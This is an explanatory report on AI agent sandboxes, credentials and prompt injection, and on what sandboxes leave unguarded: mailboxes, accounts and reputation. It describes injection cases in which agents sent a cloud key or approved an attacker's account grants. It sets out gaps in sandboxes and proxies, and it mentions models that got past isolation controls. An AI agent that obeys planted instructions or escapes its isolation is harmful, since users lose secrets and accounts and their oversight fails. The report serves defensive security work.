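# Do agent sandboxes protect the assets users care about?

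## What are an agent sandbox, a credential and a threat model?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by repeatedly choosing an action and seeing the result. People now use agents to write and run software, browse the web, answer mail and change records in online services. An agent usually works with the same access as the person who started it. An agent sandbox enforces limits on which files, processes and network destinations the agent's programs can reach. Developers build sandboxes to limit the damage when an agent makes a mistake or an attacker influences it. But many of the things users care about are outside the machine, such as their mailboxes, bank accounts, client systems and reputations. Whether a sandbox protects these depends on what the user has let the agent use and who else can influence it.

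A freelance web developer might give client work to an agent that works in a project folder on the developer's laptop. The laptop's disk also holds a cloud key, stored outside that folder. The key is a short string of characters that lets anyone who has it start and delete servers at the developer's expense. The developer has also connected the agent to a mailbox, where clients send change requests, and to an account on GitHub, which stores the clients' code.

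### The agent, its harness and its sandbox

Suppose the freelancer types, "Read the client's latest email and fix the bug it describes." The model receives that request along with a list of the tools it may use. It outputs a tool call, which is a request for a single action, in this case fetching the mail. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, carries out the call and adds the email to the model's input. The model then makes further calls to open a file, edit it and run the tests, receiving each result before making the next call, until it reports that the job is done. According to *The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026), browser agents work the same way: the software turns the current web page into text, the model outputs a click or some typing, and the software performs it in the browser.

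The model produces only text. The harness acts on that text, and everything the agent does to a file or an account happens through the harness, so the harness is the natural place to enforce rules. Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture*, describe a coding harness as a process that can run commands, rewrite whole folders and open network connections under the identity of the person operating it.

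The agent reaches mail and GitHub through connectors, which let it act in outside services and often use a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). When the freelancer's agent sends an email, the message goes out from the mail provider's servers under the freelancer's address, and the agent doesn't have to change anything on the laptop's disk.

The sandbox restricts what the agent's commands can do on the machine, using anything from operating-system rules to a complete virtual computer. The freelancer's sandbox might let those commands read and write the project folder but nothing else on the disk. Egress control restricts what can leave over the network, usually through a list of allowed destinations, such as the site where the project downloads its software libraries.

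### Credentials, sessions and grants

A credential is anything a service accepts as proof that a request comes from someone entitled to make it. Many are bearer credentials, meaning passwords, keys, cookies and tokens that work for whoever holds them, like a train ticket with no name on it. The freelancer's cloud key is one, so the cloud provider can check that the key is valid but can't tell from the key alone whether the freelancer, the agent or a thief sent the request.

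A browser cookie can do the same job as a password. Each request a browser makes arrives at the server separately, and typing a password for every page would be tedious, so the server checks the password, and perhaps a code from a phone, once at sign-in. It then gives the browser a cookie containing a long random string. The browser sends that string with every later request, and the server treats those requests as the user's. This signed-in state is called a session. Anyone who copies the cookie to another computer can often continue the session there without entering the password or phone code, until the session expires or the user ends it. Some services tie a session to one device or ask for the password or code again before a sensitive action, which makes a copied cookie less useful.

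The mailbox connector probably relies on an OAuth grant rather than the freelancer's password or a browser cookie. An OAuth grant is a user's permission for one application to act in their account at another service. The freelancer created the grant when setting up the connector, by pressing "approve" on a consent screen from the mail provider that named the application and the access it requested. OAuth is the standard behind most such screens. Hossen identifies a grant by its client (the application), account (the user account it can enter) and scope (what it may do there). The grant stays in force after the session in which the user approved it ends.

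An attacker can use grants to gain access without stealing a password or other secret. In consent phishing, the attacker registers an application and lures a signed-in person into granting it access on the provider's genuine consent screen. An agent that operates a signed-in browser can also approve such an application.

### Prompt injection and how often it works

An attacker who wants to use the agent's access has to influence the agent, usually through prompt injection. The attacker places text where the agent will read it, and the model follows that text as if it were an instruction. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term, named it after SQL injection, an older attack on databases that also mixes trusted and untrusted text. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) explains that everything the model reads becomes one sequence of tokens and that models cannot reliably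 rank instructions by where they came from, so the model cannot reliably put the freelancer's request ahead of instructions in a stranger's email.

Prompt injection is indirect when the attacker's text is in an email, web page or file that the agent opens while working, and direct when the text is in the prompt itself. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a test of direct injection that the company, which makes the Claude models, ran on its own staff in February 2026. A researcher persuaded an employee to paste in a prompt that looked like routine setup work but included a request to send a cloud key to an outside address. Claude sent the key in 24 of 25 runs. A screening tool had little to detect because the instruction came from the user.

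Indirect attacks succeed far less often against recent models, at least on benchmarks. The same May 2026 article reports that, on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded roughly 0.1 percent of the time on a single attempt and 5 to 6 percent of the time after 100 adaptive attempts, in which the attacker revises the text based on what failed. Repetition alone could explain a rise of that size, since 100 independent attempts at 0.1 percent each would succeed at least once about 9.5 percent of the time. Attackers can easily make many attempts by email. If the single-attempt rate held for ordinary mailboxes, one message sent to 10,000 people with similar agents would work on about ten of them.

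Reported attack success rates are mostly lower for newer models. Digital Applied (2026), an agency, reviewed the system card for Claude Fable 5. A system card is the safety report a developer publishes with a model. The agency reports that adaptive attacks on coding tasks succeeded 0.41 percent of the time, compared with 2.09 percent for Claude Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. In the same June 2026 card, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, a less restricted counterpart to Fable 5, had the best result yet on Gray Swan's benchmark but ranked between two predecessors on coding and computer-use tests more broadly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model to date on an external benchmark of indirect injection.

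The setting can matter more than the model. VentureBeat reported that 200 attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, all failed in a constrained coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time, and by the 200th attempt the success rate had reached 78.6 percent, or 57.1 percent with safeguards. Those rates are for an older model, but the gap between the settings is a reason not to apply a coding figure to an agent that also reads mail and clicks through websites.

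In Hossen's experiment, browser agents built on Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 read a page containing a short note worded as an ordinary workflow step. The note led them to approve a third party's access to an account or to register an outside address for the account's billing events. Without a defense, all 73 attack runs succeeded. When Hossen replaced the note with a harmless one, the agents did not take the action in any of 92 runs. Even when Haiku was told that only the user's task could authorize a grant, 7 of 10 attacks seeking account access succeeded. Hossen built the test site, which had two scenarios and did not ask for confirmation of the approval, so the results do not estimate how often agents fail in daily use. They do show that an attack can succeed when it looks like an ordinary workflow step and never tells the agent to disregard its task.

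*FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security vendor PromptArmor, which sells products in this area, reports successful attacks in simulated office work on frontier models from every provider it covers. Willison judges such numbers by a standard from web security, where a filter that stops 95 percent of attacks is a failure because attackers keep trying until one gets through. The best current models do much better than 95 percent on some tests, but Anthropic still concludes that protection inside the model will never be complete and cannot be the only defense. A cautious freelancer should plan for an injection to succeed eventually.

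What the attacker gains on that day depends on what else the agent can do. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. When an agent has all three, an attacker can plant text that leads it to fetch the private data and send it to them. The freelancer's mailbox alone provides all three, because it stores private correspondence, accepts messages from anyone, and can send email. Willison's example is a message that asks an assistant to forward password-reset emails to a stranger and then delete them, which could give the stranger access to many of the user's other accounts. A GitHub connector can also provide all three by itself, since strangers can post issues on a public project, and the agent can read private code and publish changes where outsiders will see them.

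Removing any one element stops this kind of theft. *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta*, a set of UT Austin teaching slides, recommends working out which one the task can do without. An agent that reviews a stranger's code has to read untrusted content, so the options are to remove its access to secrets or to the network. The trifecta tests only for disclosure, however. In another example from the slides, an email tricks an agent into deleting files, which requires neither private data nor a way to send data out.

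### Threat models

Security engineers use a threat model to state what is protected, from whom, and by what. In one threat model for the freelancer, a sandbox might protect the files on the laptop from faulty or hostile programs that the agent runs. In another, a rule that the agent may draft messages but not send them might protect the clients' correspondence from anyone who can email the freelancer. Both are reasonable, but a product built for one may do nothing for the other. A reader told only that an agent is "sandboxed" has to guess which assets and attackers the developer had in mind.

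A useful threat model also states what the attacker cannot do. In Hossen's threat model, the attacker controls the text on one page that the agent reads, can link to public pages, may run a registered application, and knows which model and defense are in use. The attacker cannot alter the user's task, the browser or the network, and has no session in the user's account, since an attacker with one would not need the injection. The attacker succeeds when the service completes an action that grants access the user's task did not authorize. Hossen checks this in the service's records rather than relying on the agent's report.

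A threat model for an agent has to cover more sources of harm than one for most software. Anthropic counts users who direct the agent to do something harmful, through malice or carelessness; models that take a harmful action nobody asked for; and outside attackers. A boundary that keeps the cloud key out of the agent's reach works against all three, because it blocks access whatever the reason for the attempt, while a filter for suspicious emails works only against outside attackers. The assets listed in the Austin slides are uncommitted work, source code and its history, secrets, external accounts, finished files, and time and budget. Starting a threat model from a list like this, instead of from the machine, can lead to quite different defenses.

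### The confused deputy

Many of these attacks follow a pattern described in *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988). The paper tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could use a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. The compiler recorded usage statistics in a file in its system directory, so the staff gave it permission to write to any file in that directory. Customers could also name a file to receive debugging output. One customer named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing records were lost.

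The customer had no right to touch that file but had not broken into anything. Hardy explained that the compiler "runs with authority stemming from two sources", its own permission and the customer's, and could not indicate which one it was using for which file. Such a program is called a confused deputy because it has legitimate authority that someone leads it to use for their own purpose. Blocking that one file name would not have been enough, because the directory contained other sensitive files, and some people had good reason to write there. Tymshare added a way for a program to choose between its two authorities, but soon had applications that needed more than two. Hardy came to favor capabilities, each of which both identifies a file and carries the right to use it. A customer who wants output in a file must then give the compiler a capability for that file, and a customer with no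 right to the billing records does not have a capability for them.

The compiler's write permission is an example of ambient authority, which is power a program has because of where it runs or which user it runs as, not because someone granted it for the task. Agents have a great deal of it. Hegelich and colleagues observe that coding agents inherit the user's access to files, credentials and the network on installation, which reverses the old engineering principle that a program should start with no access and receive only what its job requires. In Hossen's analysis of the browser, the authority comes from the session, while what to approve comes from whatever page the agent is reading.

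An agent is harder to repair than Hardy's compiler in one respect. The compiler's programmers knew which line of code wrote the statistics and which wrote the customer's output, so they could in principle have attached the right authority to each. A model works out what to do from a single body of text that mixes the user's request with whatever it has read since. If the model also had to choose which authority to use, an attacker's text could influence that choice too.

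### Why the user's account is a weak boundary

Operating systems were developed on shared machines such as Tymshare's, where the threat was another customer. They therefore separate users from each other and from the administrator, who can change the system itself. A program that the freelancer starts runs with the freelancer's permissions. When it opens the file containing the cloud key, the operating system checks whether the freelancer may read that file and correctly allows it.

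xkcd's *Authorization* (2013), an episode of the web comic, makes the point in one sentence. Someone who steals the narrator's laptop while it is logged in can read the email, take the money and impersonate its owner to friends, "but at least they can't install drivers without my permission." The drawing, as the transcript at explain xkcd's *1200* records, puts the user account in the middle, connected to Dropbox, Gmail, PayPal, a bank and the owner's photos and files. The administrator account sits below it, covered in spikes.

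The spikes do have some use. When the security specialist Bruce Schneier featured the comic on his blog, Schneier on Security (2013), one reader replied that malware is much easier to clean up if it has not worked its way into the operating system and disabled the antivirus program. This makes the computer easier to repair, but it does not bring back the money or retract the messages.

An agent sandbox improves on the situation in the comic because it can restrict what the agent reaches within the user's own account. The freelancer's agent can run as the freelancer and still be unable to open the file with the cloud key. But it can still reach the mailbox and the GitHub account, which the freelancer connected because the agent needs them for the work. Anthropic describes the same limit for Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work, which runs code inside a virtual machine. The design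 is meant to ensure that a compromised Claude can reach only the folder the user has shared with it, "until the user adds connectors".

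## What do the sandboxes in use today restrict?

Agent sandboxes control a program's requests for files and network connections. A program can use the disk or the network only by making a request, called a system call, to the kernel (the core of the operating system). Every sandbox affects which of these requests succeed, but different kinds intervene at different points.

Suppose the freelancer's agent follows instructions planted in a client's email and runs a script on the laptop. The script tries to read the file containing the cloud key and then send the key to an outside website. Whether each step succeeds depends on the kind of sandbox and its settings.

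### Operating-system rules on a process

The lightest sandboxes run the script as an ordinary program on the laptop and attach rules to it. macOS has a built-in system for this called Seatbelt. The harness starts the script with a profile of permitted operations, and the kernel checks each request against it. If the script tries to open the key file and the profile doesn't allow reading at that path, the kernel returns an error. Any programs the script starts inherit the same rules, so the script can't get around them by having another program open the file.

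Developers on Linux usually combine several tools. Bubblewrap gives a command its own view of the file system, made up of folders the harness selects. If the harness leaves out the folder with the key, the script finds nothing at that path. Landlock leaves the view unchanged and attaches read and write permissions to paths. Seccomp filters system calls by type, which helps block rare and dangerous ones. But a basic seccomp filter can't tell the key file from a project file, because a program opens both with the same call. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a sandbox for agent code that uses Landlock to enforce fixed rules on files and seccomp to block calls that Landlock doesn't cover.

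These tools control the web request only crudely. Bubblewrap can start the script with no network access. Landlock can allow or refuse connections by port, a number that identifies the type of service, but nearly all websites use the same port. A rule that lets the script reach the site for software libraries would also let it reach the attacker's site.

### Containers and gVisor

A container gives a program its own file tree and network settings but still uses the host computer's kernel. Whoever sets it up chooses which of the host's folders to mount, or make visible inside. The script can open the cloud key only if the freelancer mounted the folder that holds it, for example by mounting the whole home directory for convenience. The web request goes through the container's own network connection and can reach any site unless someone adds a firewall. Anthropic publishes an example container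 for its coding agent, Claude Code, with a firewall that allows only listed destinations.

Containers on the same server share one kernel, so a flaw in that kernel could let code in one container interfere with the others. gVisor reduces this risk by placing a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, between the container and the server's kernel. When code in the container asks to open a file or a connection, the request goes to gVisor first, so far fewer requests reach the server's kernel directly. Wang and Zheng note that some build tools run more slowly under gVisor or are incompatible with it.

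### Virtual machines and microVMs

A virtual machine simulates a whole computer, with its own kernel, disk and network card. When the script tries to read the cloud key, the virtual machine's kernel searches the virtual disk, and the key isn't there unless someone has shared the folder that holds it. The web request passes through the virtual network card to the host, which can filter it. Even if the script took over the virtual machine's kernel, it couldn't turn off a filter running outside the virtual machine.

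MicroVMs are virtual machines with a minimal kernel, so they start faster and expose less code to attack. Amazon's cloud business uses one called Firecracker to run customers' code. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) presents a microVM sandbox for coding agents on Macs and argues that an attacker inside it would have to break out of the virtual machine software to reach the host. Prasakis considers containers weaker than microVMs but leaves open how Seatbelt compares, because that depends on the threat model.

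In *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, Rashidi (2026) reviewed 39 papers and found that researchers almost never test isolation designs against one another on a shared benchmark. The usual ranking of microVMs above containers is therefore based mostly on how they are built rather than on experiments.

Speed also affects which design developers choose. Wang and Zheng put startup at about 30 milliseconds for bubblewrap and similar tools, 100 for Firecracker, 200 for gVisor and 300 for a container run without administrator rights. An agent may run dozens of short commands a minute, so a fresh container for each one would cause noticeable delays.

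### The egress proxy

To allow some websites and block others, a sandbox usually needs an egress proxy, a program that runs outside the sandbox. The sandbox blocks direct connections, so the script has to connect through the proxy. The proxy checks the requested hostname against a list, then blocks the attacker's site and allows the site for software libraries.

The proxy built into Claude Code decides whether to allow a connection from the hostname alone. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* explains that the proxy doesn't decrypt traffic, so it can't let a program download a library from a site while blocking it from uploading a key there. Anthropic also warns that a program may be able to reach an unlisted site by giving the proxy a misleading hostname. An organization can substitute a proxy that decrypts and inspects traffic, but programs in the sandbox then have to trust that proxy's certificate.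 Sandlock has an optional feature that does this, and its rules could allow a program to read pages on a site but not post to it.

Network rules can also protect other machines on the same network. Docker's *Default security posture* describes a microVM product that blocks traffic to private network addresses and to any website without a rule allowing it. Inside this microVM, for example, the script couldn't reach a test database on the freelancer's office network.

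### Anthropic's three designs

Anthropic uses a different kind of sandbox for each of its three main agent products. In the claude.ai chat service, Claude runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, with a file system that lasts only for the session. The code can't reach the user's laptop. Anthropic designed this sandbox mainly to protect its own infrastructure and to isolate customers whose code runs on the same servers from one another.

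Claude Code works on the user's machine, where it needs the project files and the developer's tools. At launch it could read files freely but needed approval to write files, run commands or use the network. Anthropic later added a sandbox built on Seatbelt and bubblewrap, which cut approval prompts by 84 percent. By default, sandboxed commands can write only in the working folder and contact only approved domains. Claude Code prompts the user when a command tries to contact a new domain.

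The default for reading is much looser. According to Anthropic's documentation from May 2026, sandboxed commands can read the entire computer except certain denied folders. The freelancer's cloud key is outside the project folder, but the script could read it unless a rule denied access to its location. Until someone adds that rule, network limits are the main obstacle to the script sending the key away.

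The user also has to turn this sandbox on. If the sandbox can't start, perhaps because a required program is missing, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without it, unless an administrator has set Claude Code to stop instead. When the sandbox causes a command to fail, Claude may ask the user for permission to rerun it outside the sandbox. An administrator can disable this too.

Claude Cowork has a stricter design because Anthropic doesn't expect Cowork's users to be able to judge commands. Its virtual machine can access only the folder the user shares and a folder of Claude's own settings. The user can make the shared folder read-only, writable, or writable with deletion blocked. The user's credentials stay in the host computer's password store, and network traffic can go only to listed destinations. A drawback of this separation is that a company's security software can't monitor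 activity inside the virtual machine.

Anthropic has since moved some of Cowork out of the virtual machine. In the first version, the loop that calls the model and carries out its requests ran inside, so no component outside could grant an exception. But Cowork was unusable when the virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the loop to the host, where Claude could still respond and help with the problem. It considers the reduction in security minimal because the virtual machine still restricts the code Claude runs. Anthropic also moved local MCP servers, the connector programs installed on the user's computer, to the host, where they run like any other software the user installs. It did so because some of them need to work with other programs there, such as databases.

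Anthropic reports that gVisor, seccomp and the virtual machine software have been dependable across all three products, while a proxy it wrote itself failed. This suggests that anyone assessing a sandbox should look closely at the newer code around these established mechanisms.

### Codex and Cursor

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a similar sandbox on the user's machine but starts with network access off. It uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap with seccomp on Linux. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, commands can write to the current project and temporary folders. The default rules for reading are again loose, and a user has to write a custom profile to keep commands from reading the rest of the disk, according to OpenAI's *Permissions*. If a user turns on network access, commands can contact any site unless the user also sets domain rules.

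Some folders inside the project stay read-only, including the one where Git, the version control program, keeps its records. That folder can contain hooks, scripts that Git runs automatically. If a sandboxed command could write a hook, the hook might run outside the sandbox the next time the freelancer used Git. OpenAI gives a similar warning about build scripts and other files that people or programs may run later. The freelancer's project is full of such code, so restricting writes to the project folder doesn't keep all of a command's effects inside it.

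OpenAI also runs Codex in containers on its own servers. A setup phase can use the network and any secrets the user has configured. The system removes the secrets before the agent starts, and the agent works offline unless the user enables internet access. An injected instruction that arrives after setup can't make the agent reveal a secret that is no longer in the container.

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, has defaults similar to Codex's. It lets terminal commands read and write project files, protects certain Git and editor settings, and blocks network access unless the user's settings allow it. Its setting for reads outside the project defaults to "system", but a user can change it to "workspace", which limits what sandboxed commands can read and makes the agent ask before it opens files outside the project.

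| Design | Can read by default | Can write by default | Network by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai code execution | Files in a temporary container | Files in the same container | Set by Anthropic |
| Claude Code with sandbox on | Whole computer, except denied folders | Working folder | Approved domains; asks about new ones |
| Claude Cowork | Chosen folder and Claude's settings | Chosen folder, depending on the sharing mode, and Claude's settings | Listed destinations |
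| Codex on the user's machine | Disk, unless a custom profile denies access | Project and temporary folders | Off |
| Codex cloud | Files in the container | Files in the container | Off after setup |
| Cursor | Project and wider system | Project and temporary folders | Blocked |

The three coding agents that run on the user's machine all restrict writing files more than reading them. This protects the machine well, because a script that can't change system files can't easily install itself permanently. It protects secrets less, because an attacker only needs to read them.

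### What runs outside the boundary

A product can have a sandbox and still run many of the agent's actions outside it. According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only shell commands, the text commands a developer would type in a terminal. MCP servers, hooks and the built-in tools for reading and editing files all run directly on the host. Hooks are commands that the harness runs automatically at set points in a session.

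The freelancer's agent could therefore try to read the cloud key in several ways. If it runs a shell command, the operating system applies the sandbox's rules. If it uses the built-in file tool, the harness checks its own permission rules. If it calls an MCP server on the laptop, the harness can ask for approval before the call, but the server then reads files with the freelancer's ordinary permissions. A setting that stops the shell command may not affect the MCP server.

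Users can close much of this gap by running all of Claude Code inside a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's separate sandbox program. This puts the file tools, hooks and local MCP servers inside the boundary too. Anthropic recommends this for unattended work and doesn't consider the built-in sandbox sufficient by itself. But a remote MCP server runs on someone else's computer, so an agent inside the boundary can still send email through one.

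OpenAI's Codex has a similar division. Its permission profiles apply to commands on the user's machine, while connectors, MCP servers, and browser and desktop use have separate controls. Zed, another code editor, restricts its agent's terminal commands and web fetching but runs other tools outside the operating-system sandbox.

Some personal agents have a weaker boundary even around files. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) examined OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that can work across a user's files, email and calendar, and three similar systems. In all four, the code that controls file access ran with the same privileges as the code that processes incoming messages, so an attacker who took control of the message-processing code might be able to bypass the file checks too. An operating-system sandbox avoids this because the kernel enforces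 the rules.

### How many people use a sandbox

Most people who use coding agents may not run them in a separate sandbox. In the survey for SideKernel, 68 of 80 respondents used coding agents. Prasakis found that 26 of those 68 (38 percent) currently ran them in an isolation environment, 7 had stopped doing so, and 35 had never done it.

The sample was small and far from random. Prasakis recruited respondents through professional contacts, a startup community in Zurich, and course forums and chat channels at Georgia Tech. A third of the agent users worked in security. Prasakis expects adoption among developers in general to be lower and treats the survey as an informal guide for designing the product.

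The survey's wording may also have missed some people who have a sandbox. Of the 35 respondents who said they had never used an isolation environment, 7 also said that their agent's built-in sandbox was sufficient. If all seven had that sandbox turned on, the share with some form of isolation would rise to 33 of 68, or 49 percent. Others may have had one without realizing it, since 26 respondents used Codex, which turns its sandbox on by default. So the survey is better evidence of how many people deliberately set up isolation than of how many agents run without any.

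Lack of interest seems to be a larger obstacle to using sandboxes than difficulty. Of the 35 people who had never used one, 21 had never considered it, 11 didn't know of a good option and 9 thought the benefit wasn't worth the effort. Only 4 had looked into it and found it too difficult. Current and former users did report practical problems, most often with networking and having to set up their tools again.

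Sandboxes that are on by default can help people who would never look for one, and developers are extending these defaults. Codex had no sandbox on Windows when David Wiesen joined its team in September 2025. Users had to approve nearly every command or give the agent full access, Wiesen writes in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*. Codex now has a Windows sandbox, and Zed turns its own sandbox on by default.

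### What each mechanism guards

The table below shows what each mechanism can guard when configured well. It assumes that nothing escapes the sandbox, but OpenAI reported in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its models had gotten past isolation controls. The last three columns are empty because these mechanisms don't check whether the freelancer would want a particular email sent, account changed or statement published. A proxy could block the mail provider completely, but then the agent couldn't do the work the freelancer connected the mailbox for.

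| Mechanism | Host integrity | Files | Network destinations | Other tenants | Mailbox | Accounts | Reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seatbelt | Limits changes to the system | By path | Can block direct access | | | | |
| Bubblewrap | Limits changes to the system | By selected folders | Can remove the network | | | | |
| Landlock | Limits changes to the system | By path | By port | | | | |
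| Seccomp | Blocks dangerous system calls | | Can block network calls | Reduces attacks on a shared kernel | | | |
| Container | Separates programs but shares the kernel | By mounted folders | With added firewall rules | Partly | | | |
| gVisor | Shields the host's kernel | By mounted folders | With added network rules | Yes | | | |
| Virtual machine or microVM | Uses a separate kernel | By shared folders | With a filter on the host | Yes | | | |
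| Egress proxy | Blocks downloads from unlisted sites | | By hostname | Can block internal addresses | | | |

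## What do people who use agents stand to lose?

Sandboxes leave the user's mailbox, accounts and reputation unguarded. How much this matters depends on what criminals want and what an agent puts within their reach. The main crime statistics cover crime in general, so they show which assets criminals profit from but not how often criminals reach those assets through an AI agent.

### What criminals take

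The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with reported losses of $20.9 billion. Investment fraud accounted for $8.6 billion of that, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Business email compromise came second, with $3.05 billion in losses from 24,768 complaints, or about $123,000 per complaint. In this fraud, a criminal breaks into or imitates an email account that the victim trusts, then uses it to redirect a payment. In March 2025, for example, an older property buyer in Missouri received an email, seemingly from the title company handling the sale, with instructions to wire more than $1.3 million to a fraudulent bank account.

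In account takeover, a criminal gets into the victim's account at a bank, payroll service or health savings provider. The FBI puts losses for 2025 at $359.7 million from about 4,700 complaints. Its November notice *Account Takeover Fraud via Impersonation of Financial Institution Support* (2025) gives more complaints (over 5,100) but lower losses ($262 million), so both sets of figures are approximate.

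Reported losses from attacks on the machine itself are much smaller, at $32.3 million for ransomware, which locks a computer until the victim pays, and $19.4 million for other malware. But the ransomware figure understates the damage, because it usually leaves out lost business, working time, files and equipment. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026), which covers more than 22,000 data breaches at organizations, attributes 48 percent of them to ransomware. Guarding the machine is worthwhile, but it wouldn't have helped the buyer in Missouri, who received an ordinary email and could have paid from any device.

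Verizon also found that software flaws were the first way in for 31 percent of breaches, while credential abuse, previously the most common, fell to 13 percent. Part of that fall comes from a change in Verizon's categories, according to Security Point Break's *The 5 Biggest Shifts in Verizon’s 2026 DBIR* (2026). The Center for Internet Security's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that credential abuse occurred at some stage in 39 percent of breaches. Attackers also took credentials in about a quarter of breaches in finance, healthcare and manufacturing.

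Many stolen credentials come from infostealers, malware that copies passwords, cookies and other secrets from an infected computer. Security companies collect these records from criminal markets, and their counts differ widely. Security Boulevard (2026) reported that SpyCloud counted 642.4 million credentials from 13.2 million infections in 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Track 2.9 Billion Compromised Credentials* (2026) reported that KELA counted at least 347 million from about 3.9 million machines that year. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* gives 1.7 billion from 7.4 million devices in only six months. Some of these credentials may no longer work, so the totals are a poor guide to how many people are at risk. SpyCloud's figures, the lowest per machine, still come to about 50 credentials per infection.

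Infostealers also take session cookies. SpyCloud's *Inundated by Exposures* (2026) reports 8.6 billion recovered cookies, though many cookies only store preferences or track visits. Recorded Future's *2025 Identity Threat Landscape Report* counts 276 million stolen credentials that came with cookies. Trend Micro's *From Stealers to Systems* explains that thieves have turned to session cookies and account recovery procedures because more accounts now require a second proof of identity, which makes a stolen password worth less by itself.

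### What agent tools expose

Connecting an agent to outside services often requires new credentials, which thieves can look for. For *State of MCP Server Security 2025*, Skverer (2025) and his, her or their team at Astrix, a company that sells credential security products, collected 5,205 open-source MCP server repositories. The team used a language model to read each README, the page that explains how to set up the server. By the model's reading, 88 percent of the servers need credentials. About 53 percent use static keys, which typically keep working until someone replaces them, and 8.5 percent use OAuth.

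These percentages are less exact than they look. About 30 percent of the repositories didn't contain a real server, which leaves roughly 3,600. Skverer thinks the model probably made mistakes about whether a server needed credentials, and the model couldn't identify the credential type for 26.4 percent of servers. Static keys still account for about 86 percent of those it could classify. But the study covers all published servers, and people may mostly install a few popular ones.

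Many of these keys end up on the user's machine. Of the servers that take API keys, 79 percent read them from environment variables, which are settings a program receives when it starts. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) explains that the values often come from a configuration file that the agent's application keeps on disk. Other products store credentials elsewhere. Microsoft Security Copilot, for example, keeps its customers' connector credentials on Microsoft's servers, according to Okta's *The Secrets Agentic AI Leaves Behind*.

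Developers sometimes publish these configuration files with their code. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports 24,008 unique secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub, of which 2,117 (8.8 percent) were valid. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, partly blames popular setup guides that tell people to put keys directly in the file.

The harm from such a leak depends on the type of secret. Google API keys made up 19.2 percent of the valid secrets, according to GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2026* (2026). Another 14 percent were connection strings for PostgreSQL databases, which could let a thief read or change the data. The next three most common types were keys for web search and page-reading services, where a thief could run up a bill but would probably find little private data.

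A user can also spread a key by pasting it into a chat. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software may then copy the key into the conversation history, logs, the agent's memory, generated code and error messages. If the freelancer pasted in the cloud key, deleting the message might leave several of these copies behind.

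Skills can also expose users' credentials. A skill is a package of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. For *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026), Chen, Zhang and colleagues randomly sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 skills on a large marketplace. They searched the text and code for signs of credential handling, ran suspicious skills in a sandbox with fake credentials, and reviewed the results by hand. They found 520 skills (3.1 percent) that exposed credentials in ways their stated purpose didn't require. Of these, 437 had careless flaws and 83 were malicious. If the sample is representative, the marketplace had about 5,200 affected skills, including roughly 830 malicious ones.

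The most common flaw, accounting for 1,007 of the 1,371 issues in the careless skills, was a leftover debugging message. Programmers often make a script print its settings, including keys, to check that it works. When an agent runs that script, the harness adds the printed text to the model's input. Someone who can question or influence the agent may then be able to get it to repeat the key. A sandbox around the script wouldn't prevent this, because the harness is supposed to pass the script's output to the model.

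Some setups also let a trusted connector change later. Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues scanned 2,660 agent setups on public GitHub in September 2026 (*Scanning the Harness*, 2026). Of the 1,063 that configured MCP servers, 260 (about a quarter) had at least one server whose package had no fixed version. A new installation could therefore fetch different code and give it the same keys. The researchers examined only the files, so they don't know whether this has harmed anyone.

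Criminals have already stolen credentials from people who use agents. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a 2025 theft in which malicious packages of Nx, a set of software development tools, took 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developer machines. The packages used the AI tools installed on those machines to help search for them.

In another case, an infostealer copied the files of someone's OpenClaw agent. The Hacker News' *Infostealer Steals OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that the malware was probably a variant of Vidar, which dates from 2018, and had no component designed for OpenClaw. The stolen files included a private key for the user's device and the agent's memory, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infostealer Targets OpenClaw to Loot Victim's Digital Life*. Hudson Rock, the security company that found the infection, believes the memory files probably held private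 messages, calendar events and daily activity logs. Ordinary malware that collects files can therefore pick up a summary of someone's life even if it wasn't designed to target agents.

### What users worry about

There is little direct evidence about what users fear from agents. The closest studies are interviews or small surveys, and some concern other kinds of AI. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), a study of people trying agents, some participants were reluctant to share passwords or hand over too much control. One said, "I don't particularly want to give it my Google account information."

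In interviews for *PrivWeb* (2025), a paper on agents that operate a browser, participants mentioned exposure of private information, its reuse for other purposes and mistakes by the AI. One imagined an attacker taking over the browser and using it to get into the email account. In *From Fragmentation to Integration* (2026), a study of agents that would manage people's privacy settings, some participants worried that one wrong action could spread across many linked accounts.

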